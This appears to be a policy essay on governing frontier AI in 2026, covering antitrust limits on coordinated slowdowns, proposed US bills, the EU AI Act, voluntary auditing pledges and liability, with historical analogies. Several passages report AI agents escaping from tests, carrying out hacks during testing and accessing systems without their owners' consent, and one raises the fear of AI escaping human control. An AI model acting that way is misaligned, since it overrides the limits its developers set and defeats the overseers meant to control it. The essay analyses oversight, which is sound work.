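An agreement among the companies to slow down could be illegal. On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that the companies broke antitrust law when their leaders publicly backed Amodei's first essay on the day it came out. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and object only to the companies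 doing so together. If they win, the companies will be in much the same position as the gun merchants, each free to stop and lose business but unable to stop as a group. Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks or at least allow them. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Some critics think the plan is much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that AI will be beyond human control after six more generations of models. Under that assumption, six 14-day waits would delay the loss of control by 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports parts of the proposed law but considers Anthropic's own standards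 inadequate.

Others suspect the companies of writing rules for their own benefit. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). He also objects that one proposed threshold for regulation is about a hundredth of the computing that goes into a leading model, so it would burden small developers and help rich ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). On the left, Noah wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026).

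History gives some reason to take the charge seriously. Asante's ban on moving guns northward protected Asante, and the peoples it kept unarmed paid tribute in slaves. However, the objection about small developers applies more to the threshold than to the waiting period. Congress could set the threshold near the level of the strongest models, so that only a few rich companies would have to wait.

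A slower pace helps only if people use the time. The Qing dynasty spent more than thirty years on limited reforms and still lost to Japan in 1895. Slowing down at home can also leave the gap between countries as wide as before. Amodei would hold talks with China on AI safety while continuing to limit exports to it. By Powell's reasoning, a country that expects to fall further behind has a reason to act early, as Japan did against Russia in 1904. Export controls would not necessarily cause a war, but this risk is a reason to pursue the talks at the same time.

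### Controlling who gets the strongest systems

Limiting the supply of guns has reduced violence in several places. Killings in Karamoja fell after soldiers collected rifles, and murders near the Mexican border rose after the US ban on assault rifles ended. The Tokugawa shogunate limited the making and ownership of guns during its long peace. The nearest equivalent for AI is the power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

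Three proposals before the US Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The EU already has similar powers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers*, 2026). In the United States, a June executive order only invites companies to show the government their models before release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

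| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Lets the regulator block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
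| EU AI Act | Lets the European Commission evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| June executive order | Offers a voluntary 30-day review, with no power to block a release | In effect |

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Transformer judged after the elections that their control made a strong AI law much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

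A weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's trend held for that long, AI would by then complete tasks about 32 times as long as it does now.

Controls on release can also come too late. The July hacks happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a rule requiring approval before release might not have prevented them. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over agents that had escaped from tests. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law's scope, so the investigations may show how far the Commission's powers extend.

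The main warning against partial controls also comes from Karamoja, where raiders attacked communities that had handed in their guns in 2001. An AI law that weakened careful companies or countries and left the others alone could do similar harm. Open-weight models make partial control likely, and so does distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, much as Japanese sword makers copied Portuguese guns. Willison reports that Amodei wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation but says Anthropic has never called for a ban on open-weight models.

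Whoever controls the supply also gains power over everyone else. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to trusted partners, including large technology companies and banks, and added 150 organisations in June, according to Fortune (2026). There are good reasons to be careful with a model that could help hackers, but this means a company chooses who gets a first-mover advantage.

Giving a state control has its own dangers. The soldiers who disarmed Karamoja also tortured people there. The rifles that made Karamoja's wars so deadly came from the army's armoury, which people looted when the government fell. The strongest models could likewise escape or be stolen from a few heavily guarded companies, which is why the security problems Anthropic found matter.

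A state with a large lead may also overestimate what it can do with it. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that wars often start when an aggressor believes that a new technology will bring a quick victory. Germany trusted its railways in 1914, and the United States expected helicopters and bombing to win in Vietnam. These examples leave out leaders who expected an easy war and got one, though the commentary acknowledges that quick victories happen. The risk of overconfidence is still a reason to prefer several centres of oversight to one. The American proposals partly do this by leaving stronger state laws in place, and Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

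### Who can make the companies keep their promises?

Rules need someone to enforce them, and so far the White House has mostly relied on the companies themselves. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

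On 3 December the companies agreed on dates for their safety pledges. By 31 December 2026 each will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company that missed a deadline would be embarrassed but would not be breaking the law.

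Bodies that oversee AI companies need power over the people they may have to restrain. The elders of Karamoja could restrain young men only while the young men depended on them, and rifles and cash buyers ended that dependence. An auditor that the company hires and pays starts in a weaker position than those elders did, unless it can publish its findings or take them to a regulator. An internal safety team works for the managers it may have to stop. A board committee is better placed because a board can normally dismiss executives, but the companies have promised only to aim for a meeting.

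Skilled employees may have more influence, since the companies compete to hire them. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Elders similarly had influence because they had something the young men needed. Investors put pressure on companies in the opposite direction. Anthropic's share price fell below its offer price in the month the company went public, and The Straits Times describes the company's short waiting period as a sign of the pressure to release models.

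The companies also have to restrain their own AI agents, which can act without their owners' consent, as young men with rifles acted without their elders' consent. One aim of the new controls, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An elder could appeal to a young man's hope of marriage or fear of disgrace. Engineers instead have training, monitoring and the ability to switch a system off, which did not prevent the July hacks.

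Liability law is the nearest modern equivalent of a compensation payment. The Enga came to expect a payment for every death, intended or not, so each clan had a reason to control its own fighters. The SAFE AI Act would similarly make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. Amodei would hold companies responsible only when they fail to take reasonable care. Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The EU's new strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Making companies pay for all harm would give them a stronger reason to prevent it, but nobody could pay for a catastrophe, so Amodei has a good case that liability is not enough without regulation.

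Under Karamoja's 2014 rule on stolen cattle, part of each thief's fine went to the trackers or the local peace committee. This is a useful model for paying those who enforce rules. A levy on all AI companies could similarly pay for auditors, instead of each company choosing and paying its own.

The main warning comes from the Enga courts, which lost much of their effect once wealthy outsiders and hired gunmen drove the fighting. For AI, the outsiders include Chinese developers and anyone running an open-weight model, and the accord does not bind them, however well its auditors work.

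### Preparing for slow harms

Harm can come from within a society as well as from its rivals. The Comanches prospered with horses for about a century before bison became scarce, and each family had good reason to keep more horses even as the total grew too large. AI could do slow harm in a similar way if each firm gains by replacing staff, but together they leave many people without work and beginners with nowhere to learn.

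Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI & Tech Brief* that more than 200 economists and AI experts called for action on such disruption in 2026. The economist Daron Acemoglu, well known for his scepticism about how much AI will raise productivity, told Guggenheim that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within ten years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against the risks of AI, and want governments to reform institutions. A slower pace of AI development gives people time to build resilience, which makes the next advance less dangerous.

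Meiji Japan's experience supports compensating people early when they lose their livelihoods. Samurai and their families were about one in twenty Japanese. The government ended their stipends in about three years, a faster loss of livelihood than Acemoglu expects from AI, though for a smaller group. The bonds they received in return kept the poorest close to their old income, at least on paper, and most samurai never rebelled. But the samurai had swords and military training, which gave the government a strong reason to compensate them. Peasants won a lower land tax only after they had revolted. Office workers and programmers who lose their jobs to AI may need to use their votes early to get a settlement like the samurai's.

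Dependence on outsiders is a harder problem. It helped to defeat Native people in New England when their weapons supply stopped, and the people of Edward River in Australia still relied on outside managers decades after steel axes arrived. A hospital that lets its staff lose a skill because AI does the work would be in trouble if the supplier withdrew the model or raised its price. The hospital could keep some staff in practice and arrange a second supplier, though both would make it less efficient.

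Supporters of resilience need to address its limits. It can help a society recover from unemployment or a cyberattack, but it would be of little use if AI escaped human control in the way Häggström fears. A waiting period for new models also has limits, since it would do nothing for people whose jobs existing models can already do.

### Which lessons rest on several cases

The most widely supported lesson is that voluntary restraint fails when one rival can gain by breaking it. Enga clans, gun merchants in West Africa and Dutch traders near the Mohawks all broke such limits. The Dutch did so even though the penalty was death, so a law also needs officials who can enforce it. The cases come from different centuries and continents, so a common local cause is unlikely. They support giving legal force to the accord and to any waiting period.

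The Enga and Karamoja cases show that peacemakers lose control when the people who start the fighting no longer depend on them. The two cases are not fully independent evidence, because both involve automatic rifles and weak states. The Montreal peace of 1701 adds some support, since the delegates could not stop all their young men from raiding. This is a reason to give auditors of AI companies a source of power that the companies do not control.

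The evidence that it is dangerous to disarm only those who comply comes mainly from Karamoja in 2001. In New Zealand, groups without guns were at risk from neighbours who had them, but no authority had disarmed those groups. The evidence for compensating the losers comes only from Meiji Japan, where the government was also strong enough to defeat the samurai who rebelled.

Of the four levers, slowing down has the weakest historical support. It relies on Polanyi's disputed reading of enclosure and on a theory about war. No society in the record imposed a waiting period on a technology that was helping to build its own successor, so a wait of 60 to 90 days is a guess. The agency's power to change the length of the wait therefore matters more than the initial length.
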